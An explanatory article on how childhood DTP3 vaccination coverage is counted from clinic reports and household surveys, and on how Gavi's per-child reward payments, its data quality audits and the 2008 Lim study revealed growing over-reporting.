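# Reported vaccination coverage and independent household surveys: what happened when Gavi paid per reported child

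## Two ways to count vaccinated children

Vaccination coverage is the percentage of a population that has received a given vaccine. Governments in poorer countries have two sources of data on childhood coverage. Health facilities count the doses they give and send the totals to the capital, where officials divide them by the number of children due for the vaccine. Every few years, interviewers also visit a sample of homes and record which doses each child has had. The two counts often differ, sometimes by a lot. In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Household surveys later found about half as many additional vaccinated children as governments had reported.

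### Why the third dose

DTP3 is the third dose of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine. In 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended giving infants the three doses at 6, 10 and 14 weeks of age, though some countries space them more widely. DTP3 coverage is the share of surviving infants who have had all three.

Coverage with the third dose of DTP vaccine serves as the general indicator of an immunisation programme partly because every country gives the vaccine. National schedules differ, and according to WHO and UNICEF's *Indicator* (2023), on tracking vaccination for the UN's development goals, only the vaccines against DTP, polio and measles are in use everywhere. The other reason is that a family has to bring the same infant to a clinic three times within a few months, and each time the clinic needs a health worker and vaccine available. The first dose shows whether families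 can reach a clinic. The fall in coverage between the first dose and the third, called drop-out, points to problems after the first visit. *Monitoring vaccination coverage* (Cutts, Claquin and colleagues, 2016) lists mothers whom nobody told to return and clinics that lose track of registered children.

Donors have relied heavily on coverage figures. By 2013 these were one criterion for Gavi's support for new vaccines and for American aid through the Millennium Challenge Account, according to *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* (maternal, newborn and child health), a review of vaccination surveys by Cutts, Izurieta and Rhoda (2013). Worldwide DTP3 coverage rose from 5% in 1974 to 83% in 2012 (*Global Routine Vaccination Coverage*, 2013) and has changed little since. WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) puts it at 85% for 2025, or about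 110 million infants.

### From tally sheet to national total

Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic gives a 14-week-old girl her third dose. She records it in the clinic's register, on a card that the mother takes home, and on a tally sheet, a form for counting vaccinated children by session, vaccine and age group. OppiaMobile's *Immunization tally sheets*, a training page for health workers, tells them to mark the sheet immediately after each injection, then add up the marks at the end of the session and check the total against the register.

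At the end of the month the nurse turns the tally sheets into a summary report, where the girl is counted only as part of her clinic's total. The clinic sends its report to the district office. The district adds up its clinics' totals and sends the sum to the region, which reports to the national ministry. Wetherill, Lee and Dietz (2017), in *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions*, describe this route as typical of poorer countries, with paper forms at the lower levels and computers at the higher ones. Once a year the ministry sends its national figures to WHO and UNICEF on a joint questionnaire.

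The calculation itself is a single division:

**administrative coverage = doses reported ÷ estimated number of children due for them × 100**

Reported DTP3 coverage is the number of third doses reported in a year divided by the estimated number of infants who survive their first year. Officials usually project the number of surviving infants from a census.

Either number can be too high or too low. The count of doses is too low when some clinics don't send reports, and private practitioners often don't. It is too high when health workers include children above the target age, or when two reports cover the same session. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, a study of twenty years of conflicting figures, lists intentional over-reporting as well as accidental double counting. False tallies are hard to tell from bad arithmetic afterwards, because both leave a report that exceeds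 the records it is based on. Wetherill and colleagues found such reports in studies from several countries. In eight sub-districts of Ghana, clinics' reports were consistently higher than their own tally sheets, and half the clinics had incomplete tally books. In Nepal, clinics reported more vaccinated children than their registers held, which Wetherill and colleagues attributed to pressure from the centre to reach targets.

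The estimate of children due can be wrong for different reasons. A census may miss people, and it goes out of date. Officials update it using assumed birth and growth rates, but these may also be wrong, and families move. A study of Burkina Faso in the review by Wetherill and colleagues found that administrative coverage was too high in rural districts and too low in districts near towns. The reviewers blamed outdated and inconsistent population figures.

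Administrative coverage can exceed 100% because the count of doses comes from clinics and the number of children from a census projection. The Indian state of Chhattisgarh reported administrative DTP3 coverage of 120% for children born in the year from April 2005. In *Estimation of child vaccination coverage at state and national levels in India*, a review by Indian officials and staff of WHO and UNICEF, Bhatnagar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) called the figure implausible and used a 2006 survey instead. Of their 253 yearly estimates of DTP3 coverage for Indian states, 139 were based on surveys alone and 25 on administrative data. Overstated coverage is harder to spot when the figure is below 100%, as when a state reports 85% but the truth is 60%.

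Some governments correct for these faults before they report. Official coverage is the figure a government gives WHO and UNICEF as its own best assessment. Usually this is the administrative figure, but a government may adjust it or replace it with a survey result. Nigeria's administrative DTP3 coverage for 2014 was 97%. A community survey had suggested that this was too high, so the government corrected it and reported 70% as its official figure, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Nigeria* (2022), a profile of that country's data.

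### What a household survey does

The main household surveys in poorer countries are the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), funded mainly by the United States until February 2025, and UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys. The two follow much the same steps.

Statisticians start with a list of small areas that cover the country, usually census zones, and draw a random sample of them, called clusters. Larger zones are more likely to be selected. A team maps each cluster and lists every household in it, and the statisticians choose households at random from that list. Every household in the country thus has a known chance of entering the sample, which lets the statisticians calculate a margin of error. Interviewers visit the chosen homes and return if nobody is in. They are not supposed to go next door instead. A family that is out in the fields all day may also have no time for the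 clinic, so replacing such families with ones that are easier to reach tends to overstate coverage.

In each home, the interviewer asks the mother for the child's vaccination card and copies the dates from it. If she can't produce the card, the interviewer relies on her memory, asking questions such as whether the child had an injection in the thigh and how many times. Analysts calculate the standard coverage figure from children aged 12 to 23 months, who have had time to finish their infant doses but had them fairly recently. Survey coverage is the share of these children with three doses recorded on the card or reported by the mother, weighted for each household's chance of selection.

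A household survey divides the number of vaccinated children in its sample by the total number of children in the sample. The result therefore cannot exceed 100%, and the calculation does not need a census estimate of the number of infants. Surveys have other errors, such as those caused by faulty memories and badly kept vaccination cards, but overcounting by clinics does not affect them.

Coverage figures can differ widely depending on the definition used. In Nigeria in 2017, administrative DTP3 coverage was 106%, official coverage 33% and survey coverage 50%. WHO and UNICEF weighed the evidence and estimated 55%. The official figure was lower than the survey's, so governments do not always overestimate coverage.

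### Speed, cost and who gains

Health workers produce clinic reports as part of their routine work, and the reports arrive every month from every district. Surveys take longer. Cutts and colleagues' 2016 timetable for a vaccination survey runs to at least twelve months, with four for planning and funding, one for training and the rest for fieldwork, analysis and writing. The children in the sample were born one to two years before the interview, so the survey measures doses that were due many months earlier. A country typically has a DHS about once every five years. When Bhatnagar and colleagues reviewed India's data in 2015, the country had not had a nationally representative coverage survey since 2008.

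Surveys also need funding from outside the health service. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* puts the cost of the whole DHS programme at about $47 million a year and the size of a typical survey at 5,000 to 30,000 households. Vaccination is only one of dozens of topics, and a recent DHS at the time of the 2013 review included about 1,800 children aged 12 to 23 months for an entire country. That is enough for a national figure but too few for most districts. Cutts and colleagues calculate that a survey would need 150 times the sample to match the national precision in each of 150 districts. Countdown to 2030 (2025), a project that monitors maternal and child health, therefore treats routine reports as a complement to surveys wherever the reports are good enough.

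Clinic reports are better on all these points, but the people who compile them have a stake in the result. A nurse answers to a supervisor with a target, the district officer to the ministry, and the ministry to donors. Cutts and colleagues call exaggerated dose counts common in routine reports, "especially when linked to performance-based incentives". Survey interviewers usually work for the national statistics office, with outside technical help, and nobody pays them more for finding a vaccinated child. They are not fully independent, since a statistics office is still part of the government. Health ministry employees often carry out the small cluster surveys that WHO designed around 1980 as a quick check, with seven children in each of 30 clusters, so those surveys are less independent.

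### One district, counted twice

Take an invented district in which 10,000 infants survive their first year and 7,000 of them have had the third dose. True coverage is 70%. The district office does not know either number. It has a census projection, which misses many families who have moved in, and which puts the number of infants at 8,000. Its count of third doses comes from the clinics:

| Third doses in the invented district | Number |
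|---|---|
| Given to infants | 7,000 |
| Given by private clinics that send no report | −200 |
| Given to children over the target age | +500 |
| Counted twice | +300 |
| Tally marks with no dose behind them | +600 |
| **Total in the district report** | **8,200** |

Administrative coverage is 8,200 ÷ 8,000, or 102.5%. If the office had known the right number of infants, it would have calculated 82%. So the clinics' errors add 12 points to the true figure, and the old census adds another 20.5. An auditor who compared the report with the clinics' records might catch some of the clinics' errors but not the error in the census.

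The next year a survey team draws 30 clusters and finds ten children aged 12 to 23 months in each. Cutts and colleagues allow for five households per eligible child, so the team must visit about 1,500 households. Of the 300 children, 180 have cards, and 141 of the cards record a third dose. The other 120 have no card, and 66 of their mothers remember three injections. Survey coverage is (141 + 66) ÷ 300, or 69%.

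The margin of error is wide. Children in one village use the same clinic and resemble one another, so each extra child from the same cluster adds less information than a child from a new one. Cutts and colleagues allow for this with a design effect of three, which means 300 children give about as much information as 100 independent ones. The 95% margin is then 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 100), or about 9 points either way, for a range of 60% to 78%. This range excludes both 102.5% and 82%, but it is too wide to show whether the district had improved by a few points since last year. Cutts and colleagues calculate that a margin of 5 points, at an expected coverage of 75%, would require a team to survey 1,020 children and visit 5,100 households.

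Suppose a donor now offers the district $20 for each additional child it reports. The district earns $8,000 and its administrative coverage rises by 5 points whether health workers vaccinate 400 unvaccinated infants or add 400 false marks to the next year's tally sheets. True coverage rises by 4 points in the first case and doesn't change in the second. A survey of 300 children is too small to detect that difference reliably. A national survey has a better chance, particularly when the false marks add up over several years.

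### From the mark to the disease

Nobody runs an immunisation programme to collect tally marks. Each mark stands at the start of a chain:

**tally mark → dose given → child immune → disease prevented**

*Validity of Maternal Recall to Assess Vaccination Coverage*, a study from the Chinese province of Zhejiang, describes coverage as a proxy for a population's immunity, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The proxy can fail at each step from a recorded dose to a prevented case. A health worker can record a dose without giving it. A dose may fail to protect because heat spoiled the vaccine or because the nurse gave it too early. An immune child may prevent no cases if that child would never have been exposed to the disease. Diphtheria and pertussis spread from person to person, so one immune child may prevent several cases by not infecting others. Tetanus bacteria live in soil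 and enter through wounds, so the tetanus vaccine protects only the child who receives it.

Administrative coverage counts the marks that health workers make on tally sheets. A household survey gets closer to measuring immunity because it counts doses children received, but interviewers don't take blood, and a card with three dates on it does not prove that the child is immune. Survey coverage is therefore also a proxy for immunity, though a health worker cannot raise it by writing on a tally sheet.

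When little depends on the tally sheets, the number of marks roughly matches the number of doses, because health workers have little reason to record a dose they didn't give. Paying for each reported child creates a reason to do so. This concern is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

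## From coverage targets to payments per child, 1984 to 2007

Governments had reasons to report high coverage long before Gavi offered them money for it. In 1984 UNICEF, under its director James Grant, began a drive for Universal Childhood Immunisation, which aimed to vaccinate 80% of the world's infants against tuberculosis, diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis, polio and measles by 1990. UNICEF did not pay governments for reaching the target, but Grant discussed coverage with presidents and prime ministers in person, so high figures earned governments credit abroad and low ones embarrassed them. In 1991 UNICEF and WHO announced that the world had reached the target.

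The announcement relied on governments' own figures. During the 1980s and 1990s, WHO and UNICEF separately collected coverage reports each year and published national figures based solely on them, according to *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage*, an assessment of the agencies' methods. They began publishing joint estimates in 2001.

*The immunization data quality audit* (Ronveaux, Rickert and colleagues, 2005) noted that over the previous twenty years household surveys had sometimes found coverage inconsistent with the administrative figures. A 2008 study covering the years of the UNICEF drive found official coverage well above survey coverage. Some over-reporting therefore happened without any payment per child, though the gap alone cannot show whether ambition or poor bookkeeping caused it.

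### Reports and surveys in 45 countries

In 2003 Christopher Murray, Bakhuti Shengelia and colleagues at WHO published *Validity of reported vaccination coverage in 45 countries* in the *Lancet*. They compared DTP3 coverage in 67 Demographic and Health Surveys from 1990 to 2000 with the figures that governments had reported. According to Crabb's news report in WHO's journal, *Developing countries overstate vaccination coverage*, survey coverage ranged from 11% to 77%, and more than half of the official figures were at least 20% higher than the survey estimates. Crabb also reports that the gap was wider in countries that reported higher coverage. One would expect this if most errors were upward, since an inflated count raises both the reported figure and its distance from the truth.

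Part of the gap arose because Murray and colleagues counted only valid doses, those given at the recommended ages and intervals. A baby who had her first injection at three weeks would be in the clinic's total but not in the survey's count. The gap is therefore larger than the number of reported children who never had three injections. The researchers also attributed part of the gap to weak systems for sending figures from clinics to the ministry.

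They suspected that some governments inflated their figures to earn financial rewards, but Shengelia told Crabb, "We didn't have the possibility to control for that in this study." The surveys ended in 2000, the year Gavi began, which limits how much its payments could have contributed to the inflated figures. Reported coverage was already too high before any later effect of those payments.

Murray and colleagues also called the validity of the official reports for measuring changes in coverage over time "highly questionable". By the time they published, Gavi was already basing its rewards on changes in the reported count.

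### Immunisation Services Support

Gavi's early cash programme was Immunisation Services Support (ISS). Gavi worked with countries whose national income was below $1,000 a head, and 72 countries met that condition in 2006. Ronveaux and colleagues counted 52 with ISS support. For *GAVI, the first steps* (2002), Brugha, Starling and Walt interviewed officials in four African countries, who all said that Gavi had rushed the applications. In the districts they visited there, the researchers found too few staff, too little transport and fuel, poor vaccine refrigeration, and infrequent visits from supervisors.

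Payment came in two phases. In the investment phase, a country named the number of additional infants it planned to reach in its first year, and Gavi granted it $20 for each of them. The money arrived in instalments, before anyone knew whether the clinics would reach those infants. In the reward phase, which began in about the third year, Gavi paid for results:

**reward = $20 × (infants reported with DTP3 this year − baseline)**

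The baseline was the number of children a country had to exceed to earn payments. Gavi's description of the programme gives it as the previous year's target, while *The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems*, by Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues, refers only to "baseline figures". In either case, Gavi paid for an increase in the number of children reported as vaccinated, and percentage coverage did not enter the formula. An out-of-date census could therefore push a country's coverage above 100% without earning it any money, whereas every mark on a tally sheet counted towards the payment.

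Governments could spend the money as they liked, provided that coverage kept rising. *Protecting children from harm*, an article by Harris, a member of Gavi's staff, describes how the rural district of Mpwapwa in Tanzania used $13,000 to hold meetings about vaccination with local people, train health workers, repair vaccine refrigerators and buy bicycles for delivering doses. Few donors gave districts this much choice, and ministries valued the freedom, but it also carried a risk of misuse. In a response to an evaluation of its first five years, Gavi's secretariat acknowledged one case of inappropriate use, in Uganda.

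Gavi paid on administrative data partly because it needed a figure from every country every year, which household surveys could not supply. Harris also gives a reason of principle, that relying on national data respects governments' ownership of their programmes and helps them build the capacity to collect data. A ministry has little reason to improve its own records if a donor bases payments on the donor's own surveys.

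Gavi later explained that a review committee based its reward recommendations on the administrative data in the yearly questionnaire submitted to WHO and UNICEF. The two agencies reviewed those data before passing them on. They also made their own estimates, which drew on other sources, including surveys, and gave Gavi a partly independent figure each year. Gavi used these estimates to track immunisation progress but not to set rewards.

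### What a false mark earned

In a hypothetical country, 500,000 infants survive to their first birthday each year. Before joining ISS, the country reports 300,000 third doses. It plans to reach 325,000 infants in its first year, so Gavi grants it $20 for each of the 25,000 additional infants, or $500,000. By the third year, its baseline has risen to 340,000. It reports 360,000 and earns 20,000 × $20, or $400,000.

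Clinics first reach the families who live nearby, and the remaining families live further away or are harder to persuade. Gavi's Board knew that the cost per child rises as coverage approaches 100%, according to a summary of its January 2000 meeting (Gavi, 2000), but Gavi paid the same $20 per child everywhere. Chee, Hsi and colleagues (2007), who evaluated ISS at the consultancy Abt Associates, later estimated in *GAVI Immunization Services Support Funding* that immunising one more child cost about $23 where coverage was lowest and $53 where it was 80%. We assume a cost of $35 for each of the 20,000 additional infants in the invented country.

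| How the country reaches 360,000 reported infants | Infants newly vaccinated | Reward | Cost of vaccinating | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics vaccinate 20,000 more infants | 20,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 | −$300,000 |
| Clinics vaccinate 10,000 and add 10,000 false marks | 10,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 | +$50,000 |
| Clinics add 20,000 false marks | 0 | $400,000 | $0 | +$400,000 |

The reward is the same in all three cases. A false mark saves the whole cost of reaching the child, so it always leaves the country with more cash than a vaccination does. On these assumptions, vaccinating the child loses money even at the lowest cost that Chee and colleagues estimated. Vaccination can still be worthwhile for a ministry that wants its children vaccinated, because Gavi covers more than half of the cost. But an official who cares mainly about the budget or the reported total would do better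 with false marks.

The baseline makes false reporting hard to stop. Once the country has reported 360,000 infants, it has to report more than that to earn again. If 20,000 of the 360,000 were false, the ministry needs 20,000 false marks the next year to stay level, and another 20,000 to collect a second $400,000. If it keeps doing this, the gap between reported and actual vaccinations widens each year. Honest programmes face a similar problem. Keeping the count at 360,000 means continuing to vaccinate the extra 20,000 infants, which costs $700,000 a year, but Gavi pays for the increase only once.

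Countries also earned money from population growth. If the invented country keeps coverage at 72% while the number of infants rises by 3%, from 500,000 to 515,000, its clinics vaccinate 370,800 infants instead of 360,000. With last year's count as the baseline, the country earns $216,000. If births fell by 2% and coverage rose to 73%, the clinics would vaccinate 357,700 infants and the country would earn nothing. Chee and colleagues found that the rate of population growth alone explained 76% of whether a country received rewards, and they recommended a closer look at the reward system. The extra infants in a growing country still need vaccinating, so the payments served a purpose, but they mostly rewarded population growth.

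Several things weakened the incentive to cheat. The reward went to the government, so a nurse who added marks saw none of it unless the ministry passed some down. Some ministries shared rewards with districts. A second evaluation, which Gavi published in 2010, found that ISS made up less than 5% of what countries spent on immunisation services, and that countries left about half of the ISS money available in a given year unspent. The evaluators thought that some countries lacked the capacity to use the money, and that others might have been saving it because future rewards were uncertain. Either way, many ministries did not urgently need the next payment. But the money was still attractive because a ministry could spend it freely, whereas most of its budget was already committed.

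### The Data Quality Audit

Gavi required each country to pass a Data Quality Audit, which checked the national count against clinic records, before it could collect rewards. WHO designed the procedure, and an independent consortium tested it in eight countries in 2001. Gavi then hired two outside companies to do the audits, and WHO trained them.

Two consultants travelled to each country and worked for two weeks with two members of the national immunisation programme. They drew four districts at random, giving districts that had reported more third doses a higher chance of selection. They then drew six clinics at random in each district, or 24 per country. They left out places they could not reach because of fighting or difficult terrain, which excluded 55% of districts in Yemen and 45% in Nepal. The samples in those two countries therefore could not represent the whole programme.

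At each clinic the auditors took out the tally sheets and registers for the previous calendar year and counted the third doses again. They compared the recount with the monthly reports from the same clinic on file at the district office. They then compared the district's total with the figure that the national office held for that district. Ronveaux and colleagues describe the calculation as a product of two ratios:

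**verification factor of a district = (doses recounted in the six clinics ÷ doses those clinics reported) × (doses in the district's files ÷ doses the national office holds for the district)**

Suppose auditors recount 1,200 doses in six clinics that had reported 1,500, and the district's files show 9,000 doses where the national office has 10,000. The district's verification factor is (1,200 ÷ 1,500) × (9,000 ÷ 10,000), or 72%. The national factor is a weighted average of the four districts' factors. A factor of 100% means the records match at every level. A lower factor means the national total includes doses the auditors could not trace, and a higher one means the clinics recorded doses that are missing from the reports.

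Countries that scored at least 80% on the audit received their rewards. Those that scored lower had to write a plan for improving their reporting systems and could ask for a second audit two years later.

Auditors also checked how well staff kept records. They gave one point for each correct answer or correctly performed task, and had health workers fill in vaccination cards for 20 imaginary children. In the 27 countries they audited in 2002 and 2003, 59% of the workers tested completed all 20 cards correctly.

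### Results of the audits

Many countries failed. Ronveaux and colleagues calculated verification factors for 25 of those 27 countries, ranging from 40% to 106%. In Nigeria and Sudan, the district or national figures were too incomplete to calculate one. Of the 557 clinics, 53% had recounts within 15% of what they had reported, while 40% had over-reported and 7% had under-reported by more than that. Most discrepancies arose between the clinic and the district, although in five countries the national figures also differed substantially from the districts'.

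Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, who included staff of Gavi, WHO and the audit companies, extended the analysis to 47 audits carried out in 41 countries between 2002 and 2005, covering 1,082 clinics. The median verification factor was 83%, and 21 countries fell below the 80% needed to pass.

A low factor could result from missing records as well as invented doses. If a clinic had thrown away its tally sheets, the auditors could not verify its doses, even if the nurse had given every one. Ronveaux and colleagues found the previous year's registers and tally sheets complete in only 60% of clinics. They attributed over-reporting to records that didn't match the reports in 22% of clinics, and to missing records in 14%. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues asked how many of the missing records had ever existed, but an auditor could not determine this.

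The sample of 24 clinics was also too small to give a precise result for a country. The margin of error on the national factor averaged about 30 points either way, so a country that scored 75% or 85% might have had a true factor well on the other side of the 80% pass mark. Ronveaux and colleagues wrote that the companies could improve precision by visiting more clinics, but that this would cost more and take longer.

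Six of the 21 countries that failed had a second audit two or three years later. All six did better:

| Country | First verification factor (95% interval) | Second verification factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 58% (19 to 96) | 96% (81 to 111) |
| Cameroon | 48% (15 to 81) | 89% (53 to 125) |
| Guinea | 57% (1 to 113) | 95% (92 to 99) |
| Kenya | 50% (8 to 91) | 85% (68 to 103) |
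| Madagascar | 58% (42 to 75) | 100% (83 to 117) |
| Sudan | 69% (18 to 121) | 96% (89 to 103) |

Madagascar is the only country where the two intervals do not overlap. Chance probably accounts for some of the improvement, because only countries that had failed took part. With margins this wide, some of them had failed partly because the auditors happened to sample bad clinics, and those countries would tend to score higher on a second sample even if nothing had changed.

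Chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The clinics' record-keeping scores rose in all six countries, typically by 2 points on a scale of 5, and the auditors had drawn a new sample of districts and clinics. None of the six countries could estimate its vaccine wastage in the first audit, but five could in the second. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues also cite evidence that failing an audit led Guinea, Laos, Tanzania and Zambia to take specific steps to improve their information systems, such as investing in them. They did not claim that the audits caused the improvement, because they had too few countries and no comparison group.

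Trap, Trap and colleagues (2011), in *Performance Based Reward for Immunization*, were more confident. They studied nine countries with two consecutive audits between 2002 and 2005, covering 421 clinics in 72 districts. The quality of both reporting and the immunisation system improved, and coverage rose in eight of the nine countries. They concluded that Gavi's combination of assessment, advice and reward was effective. Their study had no comparison group either, and coverage was also rising in many countries at the time. Better record-keeping can raise reported coverage without any extra vaccination, because fewer records of doses are lost between the clinic and the ministry. The evidence that the audits improved record-keeping is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they led to more children being vaccinated.

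### Comparing paper with paper

If a health worker makes a tally mark without giving a dose, an auditor's recount will still match the clinic's report, because both include the mark. Ronveaux and colleagues acknowledged that auditors may miss doses that were recorded but not given, and wrote that when this is suspected, someone has to check in the community.

The district of 10,000 infants in the worked example above shows how much error can pass an audit. Its clinics reported 8,200 third doses, of which 600 were never given, 500 went to children over the target age, and 300 were counted twice. Auditors who checked every tally sheet in the district would remove only the 300 doses counted twice, because the false marks and the older children's doses are on the sheets. They would recount 7,900 doses, giving a verification factor of 7,900 ÷ 8,200, or 96%. The district would pass easily, though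 its administrative coverage is 102.5% and its true coverage is 70%. Even an auditor who could spot all three kinds of error would find 6,800 genuine doses out of 8,200, or 83%, and the district would still pass.

Gavi paid for growth, which might be a few per cent of the total in a year, but a country could pass the audit with a fifth of its total untraceable. The invented country that reported 360,000 infants against a baseline of 340,000 would pass with records for only 288,000. If the baseline contained the same proportion of untraceable doses, the growth might still be real. If the baseline records were complete, the number of documented infants would have fallen by 52,000, and Gavi would have paid $400,000 for an increase. A single audit isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it covers only one year.

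Missing records also lower the verification factor, while false records can raise it. A clinic that gives 100 doses and loses its tally sheets has a verification factor of zero, while one that gives 50 doses, marks 100 and files every sheet scores 100%. A ministry can therefore raise its score by teaching clinics to keep their records, and it can learn from the first audit which records auditors will check in the next. The Central African Republic had a good verification factor despite poor scores for record-keeping at every level.

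Auditors could also check reported doses against vaccine stocks. If a nurse invents 600 doses, her clinic's stock ledger should show either too many vials left or too few delivered. This check needs up-to-date ledgers, and Ronveaux and colleagues found that auditors could calculate vaccine wastage in only 32% of facilities. The staff who fill in the tally sheets also fill in the ledgers, so they could falsify both.

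Household surveys avoid the problem, but Ronveaux and colleagues did not think they could replace clinic reports, because a survey cannot show which clinic made a mistake. They presented the audit as a way to improve the reports and to give donors independent information about the measure that decided the rewards. The audit worked reasonably well for improving the reports. To give donors independent information, it also had to check whether the reported children existed, but the procedure did not include visiting any of them.

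People warned about false reporting early on. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, citing Brugha, asked whether governments would be tempted into "creative" reporting to increase their rewards. They also asked whether withholding money from failing countries would harm those most in need of help. Nigeria, where auditors could not calculate a verification factor, had one of the world's largest numbers of unvaccinated children.

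### Two evaluations, 2006 and 2007

By 2007 two teams had studied whether ISS raised coverage. Lu and colleagues found in a 2006 *Lancet* article that ISS spending raised DTP3 coverage in countries that had started at 65% or below, but had no effect in countries that had started higher. This makes economic sense, because twenty dollars can vaccinate more children where many unvaccinated children live near a clinic than where the last few live a day's walk away.

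Gavi, with the Norwegian aid agency Norad, commissioned the other evaluation from Abt Associates. *Evaluation of the First Five Years of GAVI Immunization Services Support Funding* (Chee et al., 2008) combined a statistical analysis of the recipient countries with close study of six of them, matched in three pairs. The evaluators found that ISS had raised coverage between 2001 and 2005. An extra dollar of ISS money per surviving infant increased the odds of immunisation by about 10% in the year it arrived and by another 10% the year after. Odds are the number of vaccinated children divided by the number of unvaccinated ones. At 60% coverage the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a 10% increase raises them to 1.65, or coverage of about 62%. At 80% coverage the same increase gives about 81.5%.

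This analysis did not confirm Lu and colleagues' finding that ISS had no effect above 65%. The 2010 evaluation for Gavi then ran a version of their model with data up to 2008 and found a statistically significant effect only in countries that had started between 65% and 80%, nearly the reverse of the original result. The evaluators concluded that the estimate depended partly on the model's specification. The three analyses thus disagreed about where the programme worked, although all found some sign that it did.

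Chee and colleagues also found that political stability strengthened the effect and armed conflict weakened it. Fragile states applied later than others and were less likely to receive rewards, so the evaluators doubted that paying by results suited these states. They found no link between the size of the effect and what countries had bought with the money, which they took as an argument against restricting spending. Gavi continued to let governments decide how to use the money.

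Gavi's summary of the evaluation credits ISS with DTP3 for nearly 2.4 million children who would otherwise have gone without, and calls this "proof of concept". But the evaluators measured success by national coverage rates, and to the extent that these came from governments' own reports, extra false marks would have looked like extra vaccinated children. Also, according to the 2010 evaluation, most countries were only nearing the end of their investment phase in the years that Abt Associates studied, so most of the money had gone to countries in advance, for children they planned to reach. The 2.4 million is therefore mainly an estimate of what those grants achieved, and is weak evidence of the effect of paying $20 for each child that a government reported.

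## The 2008 study that compared reports with surveys

The 2003 comparison in 45 countries could not test the effect of Gavi's payments, because its surveys ended in the year the payments began. Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) were able to test it in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, published in the *Lancet* in December 2008. They estimated DTP3 coverage from surveys for 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and compared the estimates with official figures. Stephen Lim worked at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, had led the 2003 comparison and co-authored the 2008 study.

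IHME had opened in 2007 with money from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the State of Washington. The foundation had also invested heavily in Gavi's programme and paid for the study, as the *Seattle Times* pointed out in a report quoted in Healthy Algorithms' *IHME and the two words of good journalism* (2008). The foundation had reason to want the programme to look good, so its money probably didn't inflate the gap. Murray, however, had long argued for independent monitoring of health programmes, and his institute stood to gain if donors decided they needed more of it.

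Worldwide, survey coverage rose from 59% in 1986 to 65% in 1990, 70% in 2000 and 74% in 2006. The 1990 figure is 15 points below the 80% target that UNICEF and WHO announced the world had reached. According to a University of Washington press release, official coverage rose from 81% to 90% between Gavi's launch and 2006, while survey coverage rose from 69% to 74%.

### Estimating coverage between surveys

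Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues (2009) reviewed the study at Statistics Norway for Norad, in *Towards universal childhood immunisation*. By their account, Lim and colleagues drew on 590 surveys. Lim and colleagues had each child's record for 225, including DHS and UNICEF's cluster surveys, and could calculate coverage themselves. For another 78 international surveys they had only the published results and sample sizes. The other 287 were national surveys of less certain quality, about half of which came without a sample size. Lim and colleagues discarded 88 national surveys as outliers.

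One survey can supply coverage figures for several years, because interviewers also record the vaccinations of older children. In Indonesia, a 1991 DHS gave coverage for 1990 from children aged 12 to 23 months, and a 1994 DHS gave coverage for the same year from children aged 48 to 59 months. Lim and colleagues made 11 such comparisons, and the two surveys agreed within the margin of error in nine. If many unvaccinated children had died or moved away before the later survey, it would have shown higher coverage than the earlier one.

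Many years still had no survey figure. To fill them, Lim and colleagues devised a method they called bidirectional distance-dependent regression. It predicts a missing figure from the nearest surveys before and after it, together with what the clinics reported that year:

**survey coverage this year = a + b × (survey coverage p years earlier) + c × (survey coverage f years later) + d × (adjusted administrative coverage this year)**

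The weights a, b, c and d depend on how many years separate the two surveys from the year being estimated, because a survey from last year is a better guide to this year than one from six years ago. The researchers estimated separate weights for every combination of p and f, using cases where they also had a survey figure for the year being estimated. For a gap of one year on each side, for example, they had 426 cases with survey figures for all three years. They also adjusted each country's administrative coverage up or down by its average difference from the surveys, and converted percentages to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%.

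Suppose surveys in an invented country found 60% coverage in 2000 and 70% in 2005. Its clinics reported 85% for 2002, but their figures are usually 15 points higher than the surveys', so the adjusted figure is 70%. If we leave out the logarithms and use made-up weights of 0.5 for the earlier survey, 0.35 for the later one and 0.15 for the adjusted clinic figure, estimated coverage for 2002 is 30 + 24.5 + 10.5, or 65%.

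Lim and colleagues tested the method by hiding 20% of the survey figures and predicting them from the rest. The method did about as well as multiple imputation, a standard technique for missing data. They preferred their own method because multiple imputation produced implausible trends in countries with few surveys.

### The gap after countries joined ISS

For each of 51 countries that had received ISS money, Lim and colleagues subtracted survey coverage from the coverage the government had reported. They then ran a regression to estimate how this gap changed once a country joined ISS and with each further year in the programme.

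The regression controlled for country, which means it compared each country with its own past, so a ministry that had always exaggerated by 10 points would not count as evidence against Gavi. It also controlled for calendar year, to remove changes that affected all the countries at once, such as a new reporting form. Suppose country A joined in 2001 and country B in 2003, and each had a gap of 10 points in 2000. By 2002, A's gap is 16 points and B's is 12. B had not yet joined, so its 2-point rise is the best guess at how much A's gap would have grown without ISS, and the other 4 points of A's rise are the estimated effect of ISS. The regression made many comparisons like this. It also included the previous year's gap, because a country's gap tends to persist from year to year.

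Lim and colleagues found that ISS significantly increased the gap between reported and surveyed coverage. Countries over-reported more the longer they had been in the programme, and the effect became statistically significant in the sixth and seventh years. In the baseline year, before rewards were possible, the researchers found no significant over-reporting or under-reporting.

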